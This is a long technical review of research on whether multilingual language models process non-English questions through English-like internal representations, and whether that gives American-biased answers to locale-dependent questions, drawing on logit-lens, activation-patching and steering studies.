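Developers have good reason to train on translations, since a model that has learned in English what percentage of the body is water should also be able to give that figure in Korean. Methods known as cross-lingual alignment encourage this by making the model's internal vectors for a sentence and its translation more similar. However, the model may then also carry over facts that should differ between languages.

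Han and colleagues measured both effects in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They defined transfer as the change in accuracy on academic questions that have the same answer everywhere, and localization as the change on questions about local life. They deleted phrases such as "in Greece" from the local questions, so that only the language of each question indicated the country.

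All four methods tested, including the translated training data, improved transfer and harmed localization. The translated data raised accuracy by 0.9 points on universal questions and lowered it by 0.7 on local ones. Training the model to prefer a response in the user's language over the same response in another language raised universal accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered local accuracy by 3.4. The largest universal gain, 2.3 points, came from a method that directly pulled the vectors of translated sentences together in a middle layer, which also reduced local accuracy.

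Part of the loss may come from how the answers were marked. Han and colleagues accepted only Spain's answers in Spanish and only Algeria's in Arabic, so a model that switched from Spain to Mexico would appear to have lost local knowledge. Accuracy in those two languages was the lowest of the six, at about 40%, compared with 59% in Chinese. But other languages had losses too, and American and British choices rose, which both suggest that the marking doesn't explain all of the loss.

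The trade-off is not inevitable. Han and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's vectors for questions with and without the country named, and added it to a layer just past the middle of the original model. Local accuracy rose from 47.6% to 55.3%, and accuracy on universal questions also rose slightly. The local gain is more than twice the largest loss from alignment, so the model had evidently kept many local answers that it wasn't giving. The two most strongly aligned models improved less, and Han and colleagues infer that alignment had permanently erased some local knowledge. The evidence for that is weaker, because a different adjustment might recover knowledge that this one didn't.

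The fourth method bears most directly on the internal-language explanation. Han and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's vectors for English questions and for the same questions in other languages, and added it to a middle layer. This pushed the model towards English while it was answering, without teaching it any new facts. Accuracy on local questions fell, as the explanation predicts, but only by 0.6 points on average, with a drop of 2.0 points in Chinese and none in Indonesian. One possible reason for the small effect is that Gemma's middle layers were already close to English, so a further push would change little.

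## What it means for a model to have an internal language

Han and colleagues pushed Gemma's middle layers towards English, but those layers produce vectors rather than words. To call a vector English, researchers have to turn it into words or compare it with other vectors, and different methods can give different results for the same vector. Most of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

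### Reading a middle layer

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens to look for an internal language in Llama 2. One of their prompts gave four French words with their Chinese translations, such as "neige" and 雪 (snow). It ended with "fleur" (flower) and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word should go. The prompt contained no English. The lens works like this:

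1. Run the model on the prompt and save the vector at the last position, the quotation mark, after every layer.
2. Apply the model's final step (rescaling, the unembedding matrix and the softmax) to a saved vector, as if it came from the last layer.
3. Look up the probabilities of the tokens of interest, here 花 (the Chinese for flower) and "flower".

For layer $\ell$, with $h^{(\ell)}$ as the saved vector and $W_U$ as the unembedding matrix, this is

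$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

The formula gives the model's ordinary prediction at the last layer and, at any earlier layer, the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers were missing. In the smallest version of Llama 2, the most likely token was "flower" in the middle layers and 花, the correct answer, at the last layer.

### From tokens to languages

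Some tokens occur in more than one language, as "an" does in English, French and German. To avoid this ambiguity, Wendler and colleagues searched Llama 2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, and found 139. For a pair such as 花 and "flower", they took the probability of 花 as the probability of Chinese and the probability of "flower" as the probability of English. The two can add up to less than one, because other tokens get some probability too.

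Most words in most languages need more than one token. For these, Zhong and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the tokens:

$$P^{(\ell)}(\text{word}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Here $p_1$ is the lens's probability for the first token at layer $\ell$. The program then adds that token to the text, runs the model again and reads $p_2$, the probability of the second token, at the same layer. If a Japanese word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the word gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

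Multiplying token probabilities puts words with many tokens at a disadvantage, and these are mostly words in scripts that are rare in the training text. A four-token Japanese word with a probability of 0.8 for each token scores 0.41, less than a single-token English word with a probability of 0.5, even though each Japanese token is more likely than the English word. The probabilities of the later tokens are also weak evidence of the model's choice of language, because by then the text already contains the start of a Japanese word.

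*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) instead adds up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. This removes the penalty for length, but words in related languages can begin the same way. For example, "prepar" could start the English "preparation" or the Spanish "preparación". Wendler and colleagues dropped words that begin with the same token as their English translation, which left them with only 56 French words.

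### English in the middle of Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on translating a word, repeating a word and filling in a missing word in a definition, such as "flower" in a sentence about a common gift that grows in gardens. When the largest version, which has 80 layers, translated into Chinese, the lens showed probability spread nearly evenly over the whole vocabulary in the first 40 layers, with almost none on either the Chinese or the English word. The English word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word became more probable in the last ten layers. The smaller versions followed the same pattern, as did tests in French, German and Russian.

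The tokenizer seems to contribute to the detour through English. In the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of its English equivalent, while in the other languages the English word came first. All of the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour is smaller when the model has a single token for the output word.

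They also measured how much of a middle-layer vector the lens can pick up at all. Each token has its own vector, a row of the unembedding matrix, and a token's score depends only on how far $h$ points in that row's direction. Any part of $h$ at right angles to all the rows has no effect on the readout, although later layers can still use it. Their measure, token energy, compares the angles between $h$ and the token vectors $w_k$ with the angles among the token vectors themselves:

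$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_k \, \cos^2(h, w_k)}{\text{mean}_{j,k} \, \cos^2(w_j, w_k)}$$

An $E$ of 1 would mean that $h$ lies as close to the vocabulary as a typical token does. In the largest Llama 2, $E$ stayed around 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to 0.3 as Chinese became more likely than English. So while "flower" was the most likely token, most of $h$ held something other than a candidate for the next word, perhaps the context or the language to write in. Wendler and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than simply translating into English and back.

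### Which words appear in English first

Language models are rarely asked to choose a single word. Schut and colleagues had four larger models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the model's layers. The equivalents of nouns and verbs often appeared, while those of prepositions and articles seldom did in two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. When Llama 3.1 wrote a Dutch sentence about growing fruit, "growing" appeared in its layers several tokens before it wrote the Dutch verb "kweken".

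For Mandarin text, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral (from the French company Mistral), 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. Gemma 2 officially supports only English, while Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, so the highest and lowest figures fit the idea that less English appears inside a model when its training text is more varied.

Training languages explain the middle of the ranking less well, because Mixtral and Llama 3.1 were both trained on plenty of French and German but still differed in those languages. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations. Aya doesn't fit that idea well, since it has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 and the least English. The percentages record only that an English equivalent appeared at some layer. The model may have used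 it, or it may have been a by-product.

### Models trained on other mixtures

If English appears in Llama 2 because English dominates its training text, training on a different mix of languages should produce a different internal language. Zhong and colleagues tested this with three types of model. English-centric models are trained mostly on English text. Continued-pretraining models are English-centric models trained further on another language. Balanced models are trained on similar amounts of two or more languages from the start. In the main test, each model had to supply 166 words, each missing from a definition such as "__ is the art of sound that can be heard".

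| Type | Japanese example | Training text | Middle layers on Japanese sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-centric | Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Continued-pretraining | Swallow | Llama 2's, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | Japanese and English |
| Balanced | LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% English, 48.6% Japanese | Japanese, with little English |

Chinese and Arabic models gave broadly similar results. Most continued-pretraining models still favoured English overall, even though the text their developers had added was mostly or entirely in the other language. The French balanced model, Lucie, sometimes favoured English words, but Zhong and colleagues attribute this to words in the test that exist in both English and French.

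Translation between two other languages is more revealing because the internal language then can't simply be the language of the prompt. When LLM-jp translated the French "préparation" into Chinese, its middle layers favoured 準備, the Japanese word. Swallow's moved between 準備 and the English fragment "prepar". An earlier version of the work, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), found that LLM-jp favoured Japanese when writing Chinese and English when writing French. The later version found that the source language mattered too. Japanese appeared in earlier layers when the source language was closer to Japanese, while the target language had more influence in later layers.

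The third language a model passes through is therefore not always English, and appears to be whichever well-learned language is closest to the task. Swallow was a partial exception in the earlier tests, with more Japanese in its layers when it translated from Chinese to French than from French to Chinese.

Vocabulary size may exaggerate the contrast between the types. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, Swallow's 43,176 and that of the LLM-jp version in the earlier study 96,867. A larger vocabulary built partly from Japanese text probably splits Japanese words into fewer tokens, and the product formula then gives those words higher probabilities even if nothing else changes. Comparing only words that are a single token in all three models would remove this advantage.

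Tests from 2026 mostly support the link between a model's internal language and its training text. When Bayazit and colleagues had models translate between languages other than English, the English word was a strong competitor in Llama 2, a weaker one in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, an open multilingual model from Switzerland. In *OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build a model for Southeast Asian languages, models filling gaps in Chinese sentences showed an English phase at layer 24 throughout training. English was generally less likely in the version trained on broader multilingual text than in the one trained only on translations. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, the layers of Qwen 3 showed many Chinese tokens, as expected given how much Chinese is in its training text.

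Instruction tuning seems to matter much less. Bayazit and colleagues expected it to increase the use of English in the models' layers, because tuning data is often less multilingual than pretraining data, but they found little systematic change. In LocQA, however, US bias rose after tuning in every model family. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a model's American default can grow without its internal use of English growing as much.

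### Does the model think in English?

There are three common explanations for the English words in the middle layers. The most literal is that the model thinks in English, so it arrives at "flower" and then translates it. Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model has concepts common to all its languages, which lie nearer to English words because it learned mostly from English. The third is that the English is an effect of the readout, with the lens turning vectors that belong to no language into the tokens it is biased towards.

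Whether a model translates into English internally or uses concepts shared across languages matters for questions whose answers depend on locale. Translating into English could lose the hint that the user wrote in Japanese, whereas a model with shared concepts could store the language separately from the concept. If the English found in the layers comes from the method used to read them, we learn little from it about whether the hint survives.

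The best evidence that models think in English, among evidence that doesn't depend on the lens, comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to a layer to change what the model writes. Schut and colleagues used sentences in five languages to make vectors for topics such as animals. They counted steering as successful if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with French vectors when the model was writing in French or Mandarin vectors when it was writing in Mandarin. Schut and colleagues argue that if concepts were truly shared, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

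That inference is weaker than it looks, because these models were trained on far more English than French and may represent English sentences more precisely. The English vectors would then be less noisy versions of a concept that the languages share. Consistent with this, vectors for the same topic in different languages pointed in fairly similar directions. A model trained on similar amounts of both languages would be a better test, because an advantage for English would be harder to attribute to the amount of training data.

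### Evidence for shared concepts

Copying vectors between two runs of a model shows more directly what they contain. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used this method, called activation patching, on Llama 2. In one run the model translated "book" from German into Italian, and in the other it translated "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and looked at what the model then wrote:

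| Layer of the copied vector | Output of the second run |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (Chinese for lemon) |
| 12–16 | "limone" (Italian for lemon) |
| From about 16 | "libro" (Italian for book) |

In the middle row, the copied vector changed the language but not the concept. The model had evidently selected Italian before the concept reached that position, so language and concept can be separated.

This leaves open whether the concept itself is the same in every language. If it is, the vector for "book" in language $i$ might be the sum of a shared part $c$ and a language part $l_i$, and averaging over $k$ languages would leave the shared part intact:

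$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c + l_i) = c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} l_i$$

Dumas and colleagues averaged vectors from prompts containing the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, and inserted the average where the model had read "lemon". The model wrote the Chinese word for "book", and was more likely to do so than when they inserted a vector from a single language. Averaging also helped in the other models they tested, including Aya 23 and a larger Llama 2. This suggests that the languages share a representation of "book", because the model shouldn't be able to translate an average of separate representations that were each entangled with their own language.

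The experiment is strong evidence against the model having separate concepts for each language, at least for simple, concrete words. But it doesn't rule out that the model uses English internally. If the model translated all five words into the English "book", the shared part $c$ would represent that English word, and averaging would be just as harmless.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that languages shared the same structure even in models trained without English. In all of them, processing specific to one language appeared mainly in the later layers. A model therefore doesn't need English training data for its languages to share structure, although the shared part could still be English-like in a model such as Llama 2.

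Representations of grammar are also shared across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector down into features. Features are directions that tend to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a plural noun. In Llama 3 and Aya 23, up to half of the most important features for a grammatical concept were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most important for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When the researchers removed the features shared by at least two languages, classifiers trained to detect grammar from Llama 3's vectors fell to 61% accuracy, close to chance.

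Activating or suppressing such features also changed the model's translations, so the model uses them. However, Brinkmann and colleagues trained the autoencoder mostly on English text, which may have made it better at finding features that English has. They expect the shared concepts themselves to lean towards English.

Researchers have cited the same work as evidence for both views. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that Claude has features common to English, French and Chinese, and took this as a sign of "a degree of conceptual universality". Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, summarises one of the experiments, in which the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits, or chains of features. Yet *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of which layers control a model's output language, cites Anthropic's research as evidence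 that models use English as their default internal representation. The two claims are compatible if the shared features are closer to English than to other languages, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

### How much comes from the readout

Developers train the unembedding matrix to read the last layer. Nothing in training requires middle layers to store information in the same format, and some models' middle layers evidently use a different one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for two older models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. For one GPT-Neo prompt, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

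The tuned lens adds a conversion step for each layer:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\right)$$

Researchers train the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the resulting prediction is as close as possible to the model's final one. This corrects for a middle layer that stores the same information in a different format from the final layer, and gives readable predictions at layers where the logit lens fails.

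This correction is a problem for finding an internal language, though. If a middle layer holds the English "flower" on the way to 花, training rewards the tuned lens for converting "flower" into 花, so the English disappears from the readout. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason. The logit lens can make the opposite error and show English that isn't there.

Bayazit and colleagues compared both lenses with a method that uses no vocabulary. For each layer, they collected vectors from text in each language, fitted a probability distribution (a Gaussian mixture model) to each set, and calculated which language's distribution a new vector most probably came from. On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two methods did. In Llama 3.1, the logit lens still showed a strong English presence at layers where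 the distributions already favoured the language of the question.

The result shows that "the internal language" depends heavily on the method, but it doesn't show that the clouds are more accurate than the lens. The clouds come from vectors of text that the model was reading, so they are likely to pick up the language of the prompt. The lens picks up candidates for the next word. One vector could contain both the information that the question is in Turkish and a leaning towards an English answer. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method is closest to what the model computes, because there is no known right answer to check against. They also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

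The readout explanation could hold even though the same lens shows Japanese in LLM-jp and English in Llama 2. Each model learned its own unembedding matrix from its own mixture of text, so the readout could favour Japanese in one and English in the other. Only experiments that change the vectors and measure the effect on the output avoid this objection.

### Switching the language on recent models

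Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, ran such an experiment on Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They looked for passages that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. Then they copied the vector at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. The vector came from the same passage, a different passage or an average over many passages. If only the vector from the same passage helps, it must carry content, but if all three work equally well, the vector carries something more general.

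In Gemma, which has 34 layers, copying a vector at layer 15 or 16 from a run translating into English switched most outputs to English, whichever passage the vector came from. Content began to transfer at layer 17, where a vector from the right passage improved the translation and one from the wrong passage made it worse. Switches to other languages mostly took effect around layers 22 to 24 and often failed. Between closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, they worked in at most 12% of cases. The other two models showed the same order at different depths, though it was less clear in Llama.

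Qian and Scherrer interpret this as the model defaulting to English first, then settling the content, and finally the output language. The copying experiments support part of that account without relying on the logit lens, by showing that a signal unrelated to the passage can switch the output to English early. But every vector that caused this switch came from a prompt that asked for English, so the experiments don't show that a model translating Hindi into Chinese passes through English when nobody interferes. For ordinary runs, Qian and Scherrer still rely on the logit lens.

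They also tested reading comprehension, using questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and mostly wrongly in another. When they copied the vector from the successful run, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while vectors from other questions left it near chance. Because the answers were the letters A to D in every language, the vector may have carried little more than a letter, so the result doesn't establish a shared understanding of the passage.

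Shared concepts with a lean towards English explain the experimental results better than literal translation into English does, at least in English-centric models. The size of the lean is uncertain because the logit lens probably exaggerates it. It is less clear whether this account holds for recalling facts. Translation prompts state the output language and supply the concept, whereas a question about the highest mountain requires the model to find the answer. Dumas and colleagues note that another team, studying how models recall facts, found the opposite order, with the concept settled before the language. According to Schut and colleagues' description of that work, models gathered information about the subject of a question in much the same way in every language, but the step that picked out the answer depended on the language.

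## The case that English inside the model brings American answers

English words in the middle layers would matter little to a user in Osaka if the model still answered for Japan. According to the internal-language explanation they do matter. That explanation needs four claims to be true:

1. When an English-centric model handles a question in another language, its middle layers favour English words.
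2. On locale-dependent questions, those layers also favour the American answer.
3. They favour the American answer because they favour English.
4. What the middle layers favour changes the answer that the user sees.

The first claim is fairly secure for models like Llama 2, even if the logit lens exaggerates it. Wendler and colleagues left open whether the lean towards English biases what a model does, and suggested studying versions of Llama 2 with a different language mix. Zhong and colleagues then compared Llama 2 with Swallow and LLM-jp on questions about culture, in two versions of their work. An important difference is that the question in the first version names Japan, while the question in the second refers to "our country".

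### When does school start in Japan?

In the 2024 version, Zhong and colleagues gave each model one worked example and then a Japanese sentence to complete, meaning "The month when the new school term starts in Japan is _". The answer is April, and because Japanese numbers the months, the model has to write 四 (four). Llama 2 did, but its middle layers favoured "September" and "nine", which Zhong and colleagues take to be the American answer.

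A short conference paper by the same team, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?*, prints the most likely token at every second layer:

| Layer | Llama 2 | Swallow | LLM-jp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | September | September | 月 (month) |
| 28 | September | 学期 (term) | 月 (month) |
| 30 | September | 学期 (term) | 始 (begin) |
| 32 | April | 学期 (term) | 始 (begin) |
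| 34 | April | April | 四月 (April) |
| 36 | nine | 九 (nine) | 始 (begin) |
| 38 | 四 (four) | 四 (four) | 4 |
| Output | 四 (four) | 四 (four) | 四月 (April) |

The table doesn't fit the team's statement, in both papers, that Llama 2 reaches the correct answer only in the late layers, where Japanese words dominate. At layers 32 and 34, Llama 2's top token was already the right month, "April", in English. It then changed to "nine" before returning to the right month in Japanese. Swallow had the right month in English at layer 34 and the wrong one in Japanese at layer 36. At least in this example, the language of the top token and the country it suits changed separately.

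It is also unclear how American the answer "September" is. Schools in France and China start in September too, and many American schools start in August. If August counts as an American answer, so does the "eight" that LLM-jp favoured at layers 22 and 24. Zhong and colleagues attribute that "eight" to early layers that haven't settled on an answer. They may be right, but then "September" in Llama 2 could have the same cause.

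A more ordinary explanation is that attention brings the parts of the question to the gap gradually over many layers. If "school term starts" gets there before "Japan" does, the layers will first show whichever month is most common in the training text, then correct it once the country arrives. Because nearly 90% of the training text is English, that month could well be September whatever language the model used internally.

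Llama 2 ended on the correct month, so the example doesn't support the claim that a lean in the middle layers changes the final answer. Zhong and colleagues mention a small set of such questions but show only this one.

In the introduction to the 2025 version, Zhong and colleagues write that an English-centric model, asked for the longest river in Japan, first leans towards the Mississippi and never arrives at a suitable answer. This would be stronger evidence, but they give no layers, probabilities or output for the river question, and the questions they go on to measure don't name Japan, so the example only illustrates their claim.

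### Forty-nine questions about "our country"

For the 2025 version, Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which mountain is the highest. The Japanese test had three steps:

1. Ask the question in English about the United States and record the answer, for example "McKinley" (another name for Denali).
2. Ask it in Japanese about Japan and record that answer, 富士山 (Mount Fuji).
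3. Ask it in Japanese about 本国, "our country", and use the logit lens to follow the probability of both recorded answers from layer to layer.

They repeated the test in Chinese, French and Arabic, with China, France and Saudi Arabia as the countries. They tested Llama 2 in all four languages, along with a different continued-pretraining model and a different balanced model for each language.

The models supplied the reference answers, so the test measures which country a model leans towards rather than what it knows. If a model names the wrong mountain as Japan's highest, that mountain becomes the Japanese reference. The description of the first two steps mentions only non-English-centric models, so it is unclear whether Llama 2 was compared with its own answers or another model's.

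The question about the official language is the strongest single example for this argument. Llama 2's layers started with "English", moved towards Japanese for a while and ended on 英語 (English). Swallow and LLM-jp reached 日本語 (Japanese) far earlier and gave it as their answer. In this case, what looked like an American bias in Llama 2's middle layers did reach the output.

On average across all the questions, Llama 2 gave the American reference a higher probability through most of the middle layers, but the Japanese one overtook it near the end. The official-language question therefore seems to be an unusually bad case for Llama 2. Zhong and colleagues report averaged probabilities but not how many of the 49 final answers were American, a count that would be the most direct evidence of what users see.

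In the two Japanese models, the Japanese reference was ahead from earlier layers. Results were similar for the other languages. In each, Llama 2 began with the American answer, while the specialised models did not.

When Zhong and colleagues also asked about "our country" in English, all three models favoured the American answer, including LLM-jp, which learned from slightly more Japanese than English. Training on Japanese evidently hadn't made Japan its default for everyone, and an Australian who writes to LLM-jp in English could get the same American answer as from Llama 2. The result fits either explanation, because an English prompt probably leads to English in the middle layers but is also evidence that the writer lives in an English-speaking country, of which the United States is the largest.

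Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that 49 questions is a small sample. If a model gave the American answer to half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. They also acknowledge choosing one country per language. An answer that suits Senegal or Quebec matches neither reference in the French test, so a model that leaned towards either place would appear to have no lean.

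### English words or American content

A bigger problem is that the American reference is in English, because it came from an English prompt, while the Japanese reference is in Japanese. "McKinley" and 富士山 differ in both country and language, and either difference could explain a gap between their probabilities.

The published curves are labelled "en_latent" and "ja_target", the same labels as in the team's earlier test of completing definitions, which shows how close the two measurements are. In the earlier test, the curves did stand for languages. The answer was a word such as "music" or 音楽, which has no country, and Llama 2's layers favoured the English word first and the Japanese word at the end. The curves for the culture questions have the same shape, but some of that shape would be there even if the model had no preference between the countries.

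The American curve is still informative. It tracks the probability of "McKinley", not of English words in general, so a high value means that the layer favours an American mountain. Zhong and colleagues describe the value in Llama 2's middle layers as high. But the curves can't show that the American answer was more probable than the Japanese one, because they don't count "Mount Fuji" in English.

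In the last layers the problem is reversed. The model is about to write Japanese, so the probability of any English word falls, whichever country the answer suits. For the question about the official language, the references would be "English" and 日本語 ("Japanese"), but Llama 2 wrote 英語 ("English" in Japanese), which matches neither. The best example of an American answer in the experiment would therefore lower the American curve. Other American answers in Japanese script would be missed in the same way, so the averages may make Llama 2's final answers look less American than they were.

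### Scoring four answers instead of two

A crossed design would separate the two influences by following each country's answer in each language:

| | In English words | In Japanese words |
|---|---|---|
| American answer | McKinley | マッキンリー |
| Japanese answer | Mount Fuji | 富士山 |

Adding along the rows gives the lean towards a country, and adding down the columns gives the lean towards a language:

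$$P(\text{American answer}) = P(\text{McKinley}) + P(\text{マッキンリー})$$

$$P(\text{English words}) = P(\text{McKinley}) + P(\text{Mount Fuji})$$

Suppose that at some middle layer "McKinley" has a probability of 0.25, "Mount Fuji" 0.35, マッキンリー 0.02 and 富士山 0.08. A test that compares only "McKinley" with 富士山 would put the American answer ahead by about three to one. When all four are counted, the Japanese answer is more likely than the American one (0.43 to 0.27), even though English words are more likely than Japanese words (0.60 to 0.10).

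The same four numbers also show whether English words go with American content. Among the English words, the American answer has 0.25 to the Japanese answer's 0.35, a ratio of about 0.7. Among the Japanese words, the ratio is 0.02 to 0.08, or 0.25. The American mountain does relatively better in English, as the internal-language explanation predicts. Equal ratios would count against the explanation, because English words would then favor the American answer no more than Japanese words do.

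The tokens from the school question suggest that such a test would find something. If September counts as the American month and April as the Japanese one, Swallow's layers went through all four combinations of language and culture ("September", "April", 九 and 四). Llama 2's layers went through three of them.

A mountain can have several names, so the test would miss a layer's preference for "Denali" unless that name is one of the answers. Answers with more tokens also score lower when the token probabilities are multiplied. Researchers could correct for length by running the same four answers on questions that name Japan or the United States and comparing each answer's scores only with each other. They could also pick questions with answers in digits. The emergency numbers 911 and 110 are each written the same way in English and Japanese texts, so a preference between them can't come from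 a preference for English or Japanese words.

Resck and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which are another way to remove the language of the answer as a factor. They deleted country names from questions about everyday life and asked the questions in eight languages. Each option suited a particular country, but the model answered with a letter from A to D in every language. They then used the logit lens to see which letter was most likely at each layer.

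In Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, the country associated with the prompt language (such as Indonesia for Indonesian) became a much more common choice around layers 22 to 25. For all of the eight countries except Algeria, the rise was steepest when the question was in that country's own language. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 showed a similar but weaker pattern. Resck and colleagues also found that all three models leaned towards the United States, and for questions in Arabic the American options rose more steeply than those of any other country.

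American options were also the most common final choice in all three models, before any correction. In Gemma they made up 13.6% of answers, followed by Chinese options at 9.0%. In Qwen they led narrowly, with 10.2% against 9.5% for South Korean options. One of the eight languages was English, which explains part of the lead.

An American lean therefore exists even when the answer contains no English words, so it can't be only a by-product of comparing English words with Japanese ones. The timing is harder to interpret. The local answers rose at about the same layers where the model's choices became consistent across languages, and before that point the letters may be weak evidence of a lean toward any country. A late rise could mean that the model chooses its answer in the later layers, and it doesn't establish that the model first settled on an American answer and then replaced it. Resck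 and colleagues say that experiments that change the model's internal vectors are needed to show what drives the effect.

### What else changed along with the language

Even if the American lean in Llama 2's middle layers is real, English may not be its cause, because Swallow and LLM-jp were also trained on far more Japanese text. Zhong and colleagues put Llama 2's Japanese training data at about 2 billion tokens, compared with about 90 billion added in Swallow's further training and about 150 billion for the version of LLM-jp in the 2024 tests.

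All that text could have given the models more Japanese words to use internally, taught them more about Japan, and taught them how sentences continue when a Japanese writer says "our country" and means Japan. The third effect alone would be enough for them to get the official-language question right, with no change to their internal language.

Swallow is the most informative of the three models because its main internal language does not match the culture of its answers. Zhong and colleagues describe English as the more dominant of its two internal languages, yet on the culture questions it favoured the Japanese answer from earlier layers than Llama 2 did. Claire, the French continued-pretraining model, is similar. Its middle layers gave French words a low probability during translation, but Zhong and colleagues report that none of the specialised models began with the American answer when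 asked in its own language.

If English in the middle layers brought American answers with it, both models should have given more of them. A moderate amount of Japanese or French in the layers may be enough to prevent the bias, but then the amount of English inside a model would be a poor predictor of how American its answers are. A stronger defense of the explanation is that the tests used different questions, and Swallow may work more in Japanese when the subject is Japan. The published results don't rule this out. The crossed design would test it by measuring language and country on the same questions.

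Training two more versions of Llama 2 would separate the causes better. One would be trained on American text translated into Japanese, which adds Japanese words but few facts about Japan, and the other on English text about Japan. The first should improve more on questions about "our country" if the internal language matters most, and the second if knowledge does. Neither training set would include many Japanese writers using "our country" to mean Japan, so if neither version improved, that would suggest Swallow had learned this usage.

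Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, ran an experiment that comes close to this. They trained six copies of the same base model, Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, on a large set of questions and worked solutions. One copy used the English originals, and the other five used translations into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili, one language each. They then replaced a block of middle layers in each non-English copy (layers 13 to 22 of 36 for most languages) with the same layers from the English copy.

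To check whether this made the models' content more English-centred, they used Global-PIQA, a test of everyday common sense that native speakers wrote in their own languages, with many items specific to their cultures. The models with English-trained middle layers scored as well as before or slightly better in all five languages. If layers trained in English brought in American content, the scores should have fallen.

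The result is weak evidence against the internal-language explanation. All six copies began as the same model, so the layers that Lasbordes and colleagues removed may have been about as English as the ones they inserted. The copies' training material was also the same in every language and began as English text, so the French copy had no distinctly French content to lose. Also, choosing the more sensible of several statements about cooking or tools is a different task from working out which country a user lives in.

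### Can a model separate a culture from its language?

English could bring in American content only if the model internally links the language to the United States. Two studies have looked for such links, and their findings seem to conflict.

In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied language and country separately, much as Ying and colleagues had done for models' answers, but looked inside the model. They took 50 questions about everyday culture and asked each one about seven countries, each time in all of those countries' languages, counting American and British English as separate languages. For every combination, they traced which features in the small model Gemma 2 2B contributed to the answer. They then measured how much these features overlapped between pairs of combinations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

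The model's paths depended more on the language it answered in than on the country it was asked about. When it answered in American English, its paths for questions about South Korea and about the United States overlapped by 0.37. When it answered the same questions about South Korea in Korean and in English, the paths overlapped by 0.01. Cho and colleagues conclude that models store cultural knowledge mainly in paths that depend on the language.

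The low figure is less surprising than it looks because a path includes the steps that process the question and produce the answer, and these will differ between Korean and English even if everything in between is the same. Even within Korean, the paths for South Korea and the United States overlapped by only 0.05, so a shared language didn't guarantee a shared path. Every question also named its country, so the study can't show what happens when no country is named.

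The other study, *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025), found more separation between language and culture neurons, which are individual units in a model's feedforward parts. It used Wikipedia articles to identify the neurons most selective for one language, and texts such as proverbs, survey statements and stories from six cultures to identify those most selective for one culture. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not also language neurons for the matching language.

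Namazifard and Galke then switched off groups of neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting cultural texts. In Llama 3.1, switching off only the culture neurons that weren't language neurons worsened predictions about 76% as much as switching off all the culture neurons. Predictions of texts from the other cultures barely changed. They infer that a model's cultural knowledge is largely separable from its languages.

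The test texts make that inference less certain. At least some of the German material is in German, such as the statement "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life). A neuron that responds to everyday German but not to the German of an encyclopedia would count as a culture neuron, although it has nothing to do with Germany. Testing with texts about Germany in English and about America in German would show whether the neurons respond to the country or to the style of the language.

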